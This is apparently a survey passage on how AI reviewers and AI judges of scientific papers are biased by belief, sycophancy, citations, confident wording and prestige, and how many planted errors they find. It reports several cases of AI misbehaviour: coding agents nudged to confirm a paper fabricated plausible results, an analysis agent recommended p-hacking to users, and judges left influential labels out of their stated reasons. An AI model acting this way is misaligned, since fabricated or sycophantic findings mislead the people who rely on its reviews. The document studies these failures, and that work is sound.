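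The researchers also found a likely mechanism inside the models, which apparently use partly the same signal for "this is true" and "this follows". A model processes text as long lists of numbers, and the average difference between the lists for arguments it labels valid and those it labels invalid defines a direction. The direction that separates statements it labels true from those it labels false was similar. Adding the "true" direction to a model's internal numbers could change its verdict on an argument from invalid to valid, and models in which the two directions were more alike showed more belief bias.

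### From three lines to a whole paper

Modern AI reviewers usually reason before they answer, so the small gaps are more relevant. The harm would be slight if a reviewer checked every link between a paper's methods, results and conclusions, and belief made each check only a point or two less accurate. But a reviewer of a long paper has to decide which table to compare with which claim, and belief could influence that choice even if it hardly affected the comparison. Syllogism tests can't measure this effect, because a syllogism has only one link and the model is told to check it.

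Reasoning at length may also entrench a first impression. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict acceptance decisions for ICLR submissions from the abstract and the human reviews. They compared the belief a model expressed at the start of its reasoning with the one at the end. A rational reasoner should not be able to predict the direction of its own revisions, because if it could, it should already have made them. He and colleagues tested this by fitting the line

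change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief.

The slope β₁ should be zero. If it is 0.1, a paper that starts with an 80 percent chance of acceptance moves 6 points further upward, on average, than one that starts at 20 percent. Positive slopes were widespread across models and tasks, and step-by-step reasoning was among the techniques most prone to them. An overly cautious first guess could produce the same pattern, since further thought would rightly make the model more confident. But on forecasting questions with known answers, steeper slopes were associated with worse accuracy, which counts against that explanation. The finding concerns a model's first impression of a submission, which need not come from an earlier belief about its subject.

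### Looking only for confirmation

In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason showed how a belief can survive if nobody looks for evidence against it. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both triples fit, but the real rule is any three numbers in increasing order. To discover the mistake, the person has to try a triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 3, 7, 50.

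Only six people got the rule right on their first attempt. They had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for people whose first attempt was wrong.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the game for language models in *Failing to Falsify*. They tested eight models, three of them both with and without a "thinking" mode that produces reasoning before the answer, for eleven set-ups in total. Each set-up played 80 games of up to 45 turns, with various hidden rules. Without help, success rates ranged from 6 to 73 percent. Models that proposed more triples contradicting their guess tended to find the rule more often.

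The researchers then tried two instructions from human psychology. Under Think-in-Opposites, the model had to pick one property of its last triple and propose a new triple with the opposite property. Under Dual-Goal, it had to find two rules, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't, so a "no" was also informative. The table shows the results averaged across set-ups.

| | No added instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
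|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups with thinking mode | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report an average improvement from 42 to 56 percent, which matches the results for the six set-ups with thinking mode. Dual-Goal made the other set-ups worse on average, perhaps because describing two rules was too hard without thinking mode. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had less room to improve and rose from 73 to 78 percent. Thinking mode raised success without making the models try harder to refute their guesses, so better reasoning and less confirmation bias are separate improvements. The researchers also trained models on examples of the two strategies. This training carried over to a different discovery game and helped the models correct their own mistakes in mathematics.

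Whether looking for confirmation helps a reviewer depends on how the claim is wrong. In Wason's game the guess is usually too narrow, so only a triple that doesn't fit it can expose the error. An over-claim is too broad, so a reviewer can refute it with a case it covers. For example, the claim in the invented honesty paper is that training makes chatbots more honest in general, and a reviewer could refute this by finding no gain on new questions. Looking for confirmation would work well there, provided the reviewer tested the whole range of the claim and not only the practised questions. Psychologists have made the same point about Wason's study, and it is a reason not to treat success rates in the game as success rates in review.

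### A literature of positive results

One proposed cause of bias in AI reviewers is the scientific literature they are trained on. Lee (2026) argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that a model trained mostly on successful studies may not recognise failure, and may therefore miss bad methods and implausible claims.

The literature is lopsided toward positive results. Lee cites a study of more than 4,600 papers in which the share with positive results passed 80 percent after 1999 and peaked at 88.6 percent in 2005. Another study examined 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. In 93 percent of them, the researchers reported beating traditional methods, but 79 percent of those claims relied on weak comparisons. A model trained on these papers would learn from many weak comparisons presented as successes.

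*Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. It estimates the gap at about 35 percentage points in cancer biology. In psychology, a project that tried to replicate 100 studies succeeded with about 36 percent of them.

Lee says the idea that AI reviewers inherit this skew remains untested. Lee proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed. If the hypothesis is right, models should be too optimistic about the trials that failed, and reading about other failed trials should help correct this. Lee also proposes comparing AI reviews written with and without such examples of failure.

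The hypotheses that models suggest offer some support. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the puzzles behind recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. Human authors predicted no effect in only 0.8 percent of papers, but every model did so much less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the human authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. Versions of the models that had not been trained to follow instructions did not consistently do better. This fits the literature explanation better than the idea that models learn optimism when developers train them to please people.

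Bao and colleagues also asked models to judge hypotheses. The models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists rated weak ideas harshly. This shows general leniency, which doesn't imply a preference for conclusions the models already believe. The low scores that AI reviewers gave papers about the limitations of AI are more relevant, and *LLM-REVal* reports that human reviewers judged the persistently low-scoring papers valuable. But the AI reviewers may have been responding to the papers' topic rather than their conclusions.

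Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested how well models forecast biological results. The models read the results of related experiments and estimated the probability that, for instance, a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain kind of cancer cell. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities were systematically too low, and their overall scores were no better than if they had answered 50 percent every time.

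This counts against the idea that models expect every experiment to succeed. It is weaker evidence about how they read papers, because the researchers chose the hypotheses so that half were true. Outside the test, a low estimate could be sensible, since most drugs presumably don't affect most genes. Telling the models to start from 50 percent modestly improved the size of their estimates but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

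*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which AI agents started with marketable claims and abandoned them for negative results. Seven of eleven respondents had expected the agents to manipulate or cherry-pick results, but the researchers found no sign of it. Some collaborators worried that the agents had settled on a negative result too early. Two projects can't establish a general tendency, but they make it harder to argue that agents simply inherit optimism.

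### Agreeing with the user

The other proposed cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. A sycophantic reviewer may have no preference of its own and favour whichever conclusion the user seems to want.

In *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025) tested how instructions affect research scores by having ChatGPT score 1,490 articles from eight pairs of rival schools of thought in sociology. They told it to act as a follower of a school, an opponent, a more antagonistic version of either, or a neutral assessor. They concluded that instructions must be neutral, or an assessment could accidentally devalue one side's work. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) likewise notes that a prompt without neutral wording can introduce bias towards a school of thought. ChatGPT was following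 instructions when it took a side, so this shows how easily a user can tilt a review, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when the user only mentions an opinion.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to ordinary sycophancy. Two agents had a published paper with its data and code, and some prompts nudged them to confirm the paper's findings. The agents correctly reported that one analysis could not be completed when they were not nudged, but when they were, both made up plausible results and filled the gaps with numbers from the paper.

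However, overall accuracy on individual tasks rose slightly for Claude Code, from 93.4 to 94.1 percent, and substantially for Codex, from 62.1 to 74.1 percent. When most of a paper's numbers are reproducible, an agent that favours them will probably be right more often. The harm comes in the cases where it should have disagreed, which matter most for an overseer.

Users push agents towards the results they want in real work too. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped people analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. One user asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant result. Another said that dropping a particular date would make the result significant and asked for valid reasons to drop it. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended techniques like these, and the operators now audit completed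 sessions for such advice. Milder pressure may have less effect, since Miao and colleagues cite two studies in which hinting at a preferred direction shifted agents' estimates only modestly.

Sycophancy can also mislead the person who makes the final decision. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people play a version of Wason's rule-guessing game with help from a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their guesses, to about the same degree as a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. They argue that examples chosen to fit a person's current guess raise confidence without bringing the person closer to the truth. An editor who discusses a promising paper with a chatbot could run the same risk.

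*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) notes that models often give way when a user disputes their answer in conversation, but identify the better answer more reliably when they see both answers at once. An AI reviewer may therefore be more likely to give way when it exchanges messages with authors than when it compares the paper and the objection side by side.

A tester could separate sycophancy from the model's own preference by giving reviewers the matched versions of the honesty paper and varying what they are told about the editor's opinion. One group would learn that the editor expects the training to work, another that the editor expects it to fail, and a third would hear nothing about the editor's view. If reviewers overlook the flaw mainly when the result agrees with the editor, the cause is sycophancy. If the third group still overlooks it more often when training appears to help, the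 preference is the model's own, and neutral instructions will not remove it.

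## How fluency, citations and prestige affect AI judges

An AI judge that is otherwise neutral about a conclusion may favour it because of how the author presents it. Researchers measure this by giving the judge versions of the same text that differ in one feature, such as a citation or the name of a famous university, and counting how often the verdict changes.

### A wrong answer with an invented citation

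A tester can check whether a citation sways an AI judge by asking it what happens to a phone that stays on its charger after reaching 100 percent. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, and a wrong answer is that the phone dies. The tester first shows the judge both answers in plain wording, then attributes the wrong one to an invented 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." and asks again. If the judge switches to the wrong answer, and does so in repeated runs, the citation is the likely cause. The tester should also show the answers in both orders, because some judges favour whichever comes first.

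Testers need to measure how often a judge errs when both answers are plainly worded. For example, a judge might choose the wrong answer to 10 of 100 questions when both answers are plain, and to 25 when the wrong answers have citations. The citations then added 15 mistakes, but a tester who skipped the plain comparison might attribute all 25 to the citations.

Length was one of the first features researchers studied. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, whose benchmark MT-Bench helped to popularise AI judges, reported that judges tended to favour longer answers. In 2024 another benchmark, AlpacaEval, gained a version that corrects for length. That year Jiayi Ye and colleagues also listed deference to authority among judges' biases. The preference for length persists, but varies by model. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found it in two general-purpose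 open models, Gemma and Qwen, but hardly at all in Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge.

### Warning the judge, or asking it to think again

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three judges on the phone question and others like it. They made each wrong answer more convincing by adding invented citations, using confident phrases such as "indisputable fact", or laying out a faulty maths solution like a textbook. Each test had 500 pairs of answers. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer; guessing would score 50 percent.

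| Judge and feature of the wrong answer | Ordinary instructions | Warned about the feature | Asked to check its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, invented citation | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, invented citation | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B, invented citation | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, confident wording | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, confident wording | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
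| Gemma 4 26B, confident wording | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, textbook layout | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, textbook layout | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B, textbook layout | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

All three judges did worst against invented citations, and Gemma did no better than chance. But Yin and colleagues also rewrote the correct answers to sound casual, hesitant or untidy, and they do not report how the judges did on the same pairs in plain wording. The questions in the citation test came from a collection about popular misconceptions, so the judges might have got some of them wrong even without the citations.

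The warnings are better evidence that the citations mattered, because they raised accuracy by 12 to 24 points without changing the answers. But they do not show that the judges became more discerning. Only wrong answers had citations in this test, so a judge that distrusted every citation would also have scored higher.

Asking the judge to check its own verdict helped less with citations than the warning did. Claude had chosen 106 wrong answers under ordinary instructions. It got 62 of these right with the warning and 28 with the self-check. When the researchers asked Claude to look for any systematic bias, without naming a type, its accuracy rose only to 80.8 percent.

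In one case, a self-check failed to flag a judge's mistake on a question about what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in *The Lancet* had confirmed. The judge chose an answer stating that Wakefield had documented a link between vaccination and autism in 1998. Its self-check included the facts that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but still labeled the verdict unbiased because the answer addressed the question more directly. Checking whether the reference existed would not have exposed the problem either, because Wakefield's paper is real, although the journal retracted it.

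### The cost of ignoring citations

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave three AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, but one answer in each pair also displayed citations or source labels. The judges could declare a tie, which was the right response. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9 percent and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2 percent. Extra length did not explain the effect, and source labels had a stronger influence than the text of the evidence. Instructing a judge to ignore citations can make it overlook real differences in quality.

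The same judges were at least 93 percent accurate when one answer was clearly wrong, even if the wrong answer displayed sources. Zhao and colleagues created these errors by changing a correct final answer, which probably made them easier to spot than the popular misconceptions that Yin and colleagues used. Citations may have the most influence when a judge has few other reasons to prefer one answer.

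Faulty research often has a correct-looking answer but a gap in the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs of answers like this, in which both answers reached the right conclusion but the one with citations left out or weakened a necessary step. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. As the researchers told the AI judges more firmly to ignore citations, the judges stopped choosing the worse answer, but they also began to declare ties where people saw a clear difference. An overseer given such an instruction might be less swayed by citations and still fail to notice a missing step.

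A two-stage procedure worked better. A model first rewrote each answer as a record of its conclusion, supporting steps and any missing support, leaving out the source labels. The judge then compared the records and chose the more complete answer in 96.5 to 100 percent of cases. This procedure takes twice as many model calls and depends on the first stage identifying what is missing.

Adding references doesn't always help an answer. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions and estimated the effect of each feature while holding length and several other features constant. Human judges slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations in total. Four AI judges favoured variety more strongly. An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5 to 8 percentage points with them,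 compared with 2 with people. Skywork strongly favoured answers with fewer citations, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference on citation count.

Only the human judges could open the cited papers. Answers with more varied sources may also be better in ways the analysis did not capture, so these figures are weaker evidence of bias than an experiment that changes only the citations. They do show that an AI judge can respond to a bibliography without reading the papers it lists.

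### Labels that judges leave out of their reasons

A judge's written reasons may not reveal what swayed it. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a sentence about who had written each text, or when, and then swapped the labels.

GPT-4o chose the first answer to the everyday questions 62 percent of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the other answer to an unknown source. When the labels were swapped, it chose the same answers 44 percent of the time. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, but 42 percent of the time when the dates were reversed. For Gemini, the figures were 58 and 42 percent. Some other differences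 were only 3 to 7 points, too small to support a firm conclusion from 100 pairs.

Neither model mentioned a label when explaining its choices. Both cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. The prompt asked only for a brief explanation, so the models may not have been hiding anything. But a person who audited the explanations would have missed the labels' influence, which showed up when the labels were swapped.

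Telling a judge to disregard such information may not be enough. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites an experiment in which judges moved towards earlier scores they had seen, even after being told to disregard them. It also cites a study in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so they do not follow every cue.

### Confident papers and papers written by AI

AI reviewers of whole papers also respond to confident wording. *Style over Substance?* compared a confident and a hesitant version of each of its 504 submissions, both written under instructions to leave the claims and evidence unchanged. Six AI reviewers scored the versions separately. The last two columns of the table show how many papers crossed the acceptance threshold in only one style.

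| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

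Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL rarely changed a decision because they accepted nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided preference, although its scores for the original papers agreed with human scores better than human reviewers agreed with one another. A model can therefore agree well with people on ordinary papers and still respond strongly to style.

The reviewers seem to have penalised hesitation more than they rewarded confidence. All six scored the hesitant versions lower than the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher. The hesitant versions contained 13.6 hedges, such as "may" or "appears", per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and some of the added hedges may have weakened the claims themselves. Even so, a reviewer that marks papers down for hedges gives careful authors a reason to remove them.

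Vocabulary had little effect. The researchers also wrote grammatical versions in the styles of native and non-native English speakers, and none of the six reviewers significantly preferred either. When three of the reviewers were told to give style substantial weight, they clearly preferred the native versions, so the test could have detected a preference.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested a wider range of changes on 120 papers and found that the effects depended on what was changed and which model reviewed the paper. Some rewrites meant to impress lowered the score. One style of writing is therefore unlikely to work on every AI reviewer.

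*Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller experiment on blatant exaggeration. The researchers added sentences to one paper's abstract and conclusion that inflated its contribution without giving any data. GPT-4o's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.4 out of 100 over five runs of each version. But chance could easily have produced the difference, and two of the five runs with the exaggerated version scored 85, no higher than the original's lowest score.

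AI reviewers may also favour papers written by AI models. *LLM-REVal* took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had DeepSeek models write a paper from the keywords of each. The models predicted experimental results instead of running experiments, but the study capped each predicted improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper.

| AI reviewer | Average score, human-written | Average score, AI-written | Accepted, human-written | Accepted, AI-written |
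|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The differences in score are modest, but many papers were close to the acceptance threshold of 6. A preference for text from the reviewer's own model family can't fully explain the differences, because GPT-5.5 showed the widest gap, not the DeepSeek reviewer. A preference for longer papers can't explain them either, because the AI-written papers were shorter. The AI-written papers also used a larger proportion of distinct words, but shorter texts generally do, so this isn't good evidence of a richer vocabulary.

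Human checkers did not share the AI reviewers' strongest preferences. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared the 15 pairs of papers in which the AI reviewers had most strongly favoured the AI-written paper. Two people judged each pair, without knowing who had written the papers. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgements and the AI-written one in 10, and called the other three ties. Because the pairs were selected this way, the result is weak evidence about the other 85.

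More than half of the AI-written papers passed even though nobody had run the experiments they described. A human referee with only the text might also have missed this. So an overseer checking AI agents' work needs the code and logs as well as the finished paper.

### Famous universities

Researchers test the effect of prestige by giving an AI reviewer the same paper with different author names and institutions. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, did this with nine older models and 252 ICLR submissions. They paired each paper with eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, then compared the scores.

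Every model favoured authors from highly ranked universities, though most comparisons ended in a tie. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the accepted papers a higher score when the author was from a highly ranked university in 25 percent of comparisons, and when the author was from a lower-ranked one in 7 percent. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7 and 1.1 percent. A long publication record and a senior post also raised scores. The author's gender had a smaller effect, which differed between models.

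Tied scores can hide a preference. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number. Suppose that for a paper from a little-known university, it assigns 60 percent to a 6 and 40 percent to a 5, and that for the same paper from a famous university, it assigns 70 and 30 percent. It writes 6 both times, but the probability-weighted average rises from 5.6 to 5.7. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the highly ranked university in 57 percent of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 28 percent. The preference would matter if an editor averaged many scores or if the paper were close to the boundary between two scores.

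Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found that university prestige had small effects. They had GPT-4o-mini review ten papers from a leading general science journal as though the authors worked at Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities nearby. The less prestigious affiliations lowered quality scores by about 1 percent when the model acted as an editor and by 0.6 percent when it acted as a reviewer. The rate of recommended rejections rose from 6.7 to 7.2 percent, a barely significant difference. These were all good, already published papers, so few were close to being rejected. Prestige might affect more decisions about borderline work.

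The effect on GPT-4o-mini is far smaller than the 19-point difference in acceptance that Okike found when human referees saw two famous names. The studies used different papers and different degrees of fame, so this doesn't prove that AI reviewers are fairer. Deleting names before a model reads a paper is easy, but it doesn't always hide who wrote it. GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers without seeing their names, apparently because its training data included the titles and authors. The researchers had to reword titles and abstracts to prevent this.

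### Three ways a citation can fail

A paper may cite work that does not exist, cite real work that does not support its claim, or cite everything accurately and still reach a false conclusion. The invented honesty paper has only the last fault, but other versions of it could have the others.

| Fault | Example in the honesty paper | What a reviewer must do to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited work does not exist | It cites an invented survey of chatbot honesty | Search for the survey |
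| The cited work does not support the claim | It cites a real survey for a figure that the survey does not contain | Open the survey and read the relevant part |
| The citations are accurate but the conclusion is false | It cites the survey correctly, but its own gain disappears on new questions | Compare the paper's table with its abstract |

Human reviewers often miss even invented references, which are the easiest to check. GPTZero, which makes tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had accepted in 2025 and found 100 invented or badly corrupted references in 53 of them. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

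*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted the 100 references by their most obvious fault. Sixty-six were entirely invented. Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as a real paper's author list with the wrong title. Four had a working link or identifier that led to an unrelated paper, so a reviewer who clicked on it would have found a real article and might not have checked further. Two contained unfinished text, including an author named "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible title that matched no real work.

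We can't tell from these figures what share of invented references reviewers catch, because the scan covered only accepted papers. Some reviewers may also have noticed a bad reference and thought it too minor to mention. But anyone who had checked the reference to "Firstname Lastname" would probably have objected to it. Most reviewers presumably trust the bibliography and spend their time on the argument.

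Invented references are becoming more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes an audit of biomedical papers that found invented references in about 1 in 2,828 papers in 2023 and about 1 in 277 in early 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 such papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

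An invented reference is also a useful warning that the rest of a paper may be faulty. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) studied arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before review. By August 2025, invented references were 4.5 times as common in manuscripts its moderators rejected as in those they accepted. The moderators do not systematically check references, so they were probably responding to other faults. Even so, an estimated 78.8 percent of the invented references got past them.

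Software can find most invented references by searching databases, provided it checks that the authors, title and link all belong to the same work. These searches cannot detect when a real paper is cited for a claim it does not support. GPTZero's scan was not designed to look for that fault, so Ansari's figures don't measure how common it is. An AI reviewer could check for it by comparing each claim with its source, but this takes much longer, and many sources are behind paywalls.

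The honesty paper would pass both checks. A reviewer might even trust the paper more after a citation checker found no problems, although the checker would not have compared the table with the abstract.

### When polish is reasonable evidence

Using these cues is not always a bias, because careful writing and careful research often go together, and a well-equipped laboratory may well run better experiments. A reader with two minutes to choose between papers could reasonably rely on them. How useful the cues are depends on how much more often they appear in sound papers than in unsound ones.

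Suppose 80 percent of papers are sound. When authors write without AI, 80 percent of sound papers and 40 percent of unsound ones are polished. Then suppose some authors start using a language model that can polish any paper.

| Who uses the model | Sound papers that are polished | Unsound papers that are polished | Share of polished papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 40% | 89% |
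| Half of all authors | 90% | 70% | 84% |
| All authors | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Half the authors of sound papers and 90% of the authors of unsound ones | 90% | 94% | 79% |

Once everyone uses the model, a polished paper is no more likely to be sound than any other. A reviewer that learned from older papers to trust good prose would still expect 11 percent of polished papers to be unsound, when the true figure had risen to 20 percent. In the last row, polish is very weak evidence against a paper, because careless authors rely on the model more. A similar effect may explain why *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* found that complex writing was associated with worse review outcomes in manuscripts written with AI.

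A long, relevant bibliography used to suggest that the author had at least searched the literature, but a model can now produce one in seconds. Citations are better evidence if the reviewer opens them, because the author then needs sources that support the claims.

An affiliation is harder to fake, so it may remain more useful as evidence. Howell and colleagues argue that prestige carried no information about the work in their experiment, because the text was identical in every version. That is true of anything a reviewer can check in the text, but a reviewer can't see whether the researchers recorded their data carefully, and a laboratory's reputation might be some evidence of that. The university's name is weaker evidence than the laboratory's own record, and using it penalises good researchers at less famous places. Asking for the data would be fairer and more informative.

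Polish, citations and prestige can reasonably affect how closely a reviewer scrutinizes the parts of the work it can't see, but they are irrelevant to comparisons it can make itself. For example, the honesty paper's table would contradict its abstract just as clearly if the paper came from Stanford and cited 200 sources correctly.

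## How many planted errors AI reviewers find, and what raises the number

In tests from 2026, the best AI reviewers found roughly 70 to 80 percent of the errors researchers had planted in full-length papers. They did much worse on some of the errors most likely to make a conclusion wrong, and they struggled to notice important omissions.

### From 13 short papers to 713 full ones

Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error, and asked GPT-4 to check them. GPT-4 found seven of the errors, counting an error as found if any of its nine answers about the paper identified it. It found five when given each paper all at once, six when the instructions also included a worked example, and seven when given a few sentences at a time. None of the six papers whose errors it missed contained a complete proof, so there was no faulty step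 to catch, and GPT-4 needed outside knowledge to tell that the claim was false.

Errors in full-length papers were harder to find. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to have prompted a correction or retraction. The best model tested in 2025 found about 21 percent of the errors.

Late that year, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test built from errors that undermine a paper's main claims. A model listed the central claims of papers from ICML, a large machine-learning conference, then rewrote passages so that one of the claims no longer held. Five models reviewed the resulting 713 altered papers and returned up to ten suspicious passages for each, ranked by importance. GPT 5, the best of the five, included the planted error among its passages in 39.1 percent of cases and ranked it first in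 9 percent.

Xi and colleagues deliberately made their test hard. After a model planted an error in a paper, a fresh copy of the same model searched for it, and the researchers discarded any error the copy found. Only 7 percent of GPT 5's errors survived this and the earlier filters. In the main test, GPT 5 still found 31 percent of its own surviving errors. The main test's more lenient scoring probably explains part of this, but a model may also miss an error on one reading and catch it on the next.

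These scores and the higher ones from 2026 do not form a trend, because the tests differ too much in difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, found 11 percent of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in machine-learning papers and 42 percent of those that Litvak planted in psychology papers. With longer instructions, it found 51 percent of the errors in the machine-learning papers. These figures are also not comparable with the roughly 30 percent of major errors that the BMJ's human referees found. Comparisons within a single test are more useful, and they don't always favour newer models. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors and the older Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59.

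### A test with 357 errors

Zubeldia and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests, on 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine-learning preprints. They made three altered copies of each paper and planted four errors in each copy, one each in the citations, the numbers, the mathematics and the general text. They also varied how obvious the errors were. A subtle numerical error changed a ratio in the abstract from 0.34 to 0.35, while the body still gave 0.34. A clear one said a method was 200 times faster and had cut a calculation from 13 hours to 6 minutes, when the correct time was 4 minutes. A blatant one changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total was 357.

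The twelve systems included three general-purpose models, each with short and long instructions, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own reviewer, Skepthical, which combines several models with software that checks the models' objections. The software runs code to check numbers, uses an algebra program to check equations, and downloads cited papers to check what they say. The table shows the percentage of errors that five of the systems found, with astrophysics first and machine learning second. The results for the general-purpose models and Claude Code are with the long instructions.

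| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General text | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Code | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |

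Two small models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3 percent of the errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on. Learning to write review-like text evidently doesn't teach a small model to find mistakes.

Reviewers usually found blatant errors more easily than subtle ones, but in the general text they found the errors labelled clear less often than the subtle ones. The subtle errors there were typos, repeated words and similar slips. On average, the more capable reviewers found 54 percent of them in astrophysics and 71 percent in machine learning. The same reviewers found only 41 and 45 percent of the clear errors, which included methods that contradicted the results and references to evidence that appeared nowhere in the paper. An author who sees misspellings corrected in such a review might conclude that the reviewer read the paper closely.

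These rates may be slightly too high. One of the researchers checked a single paper by hand and rejected five detections that the panel of AI models had accepted, which lowered the detection rate on that paper from 35 to 31 percent.

Most of the systems raised few clearly false objections to the clean copies. Skepthical made 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and three were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often. Across the stronger systems, 30 percent were false in astrophysics papers and 67 percent in machine learning papers, compared with 3 percent of objections to the general text. Editors therefore have good reason to check a claimed error in an equation before acting on it.

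Skepthical's 106 objections average about seven for each paper with no planted errors. Many were probably correct. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts checked 316 possible mistakes that an AI system had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 83.2 percent. So an editor can't reject every paper in which a reviewer finds a genuine error, and a high detection rate is useful only if the reviewer can also tell which errors matter.

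### Instructions, tools and compulsory checks

Zubeldia and colleagues compared three sets of instructions. The shortest was one sentence asking for a journal referee's report. A 471-word checklist told the reviewer to examine citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency, with a brief example of each. The longest was nearly 6,000 words and contained the full instructions for Skepthical's modules. The table gives the percentage of all errors found, again with astrophysics first.

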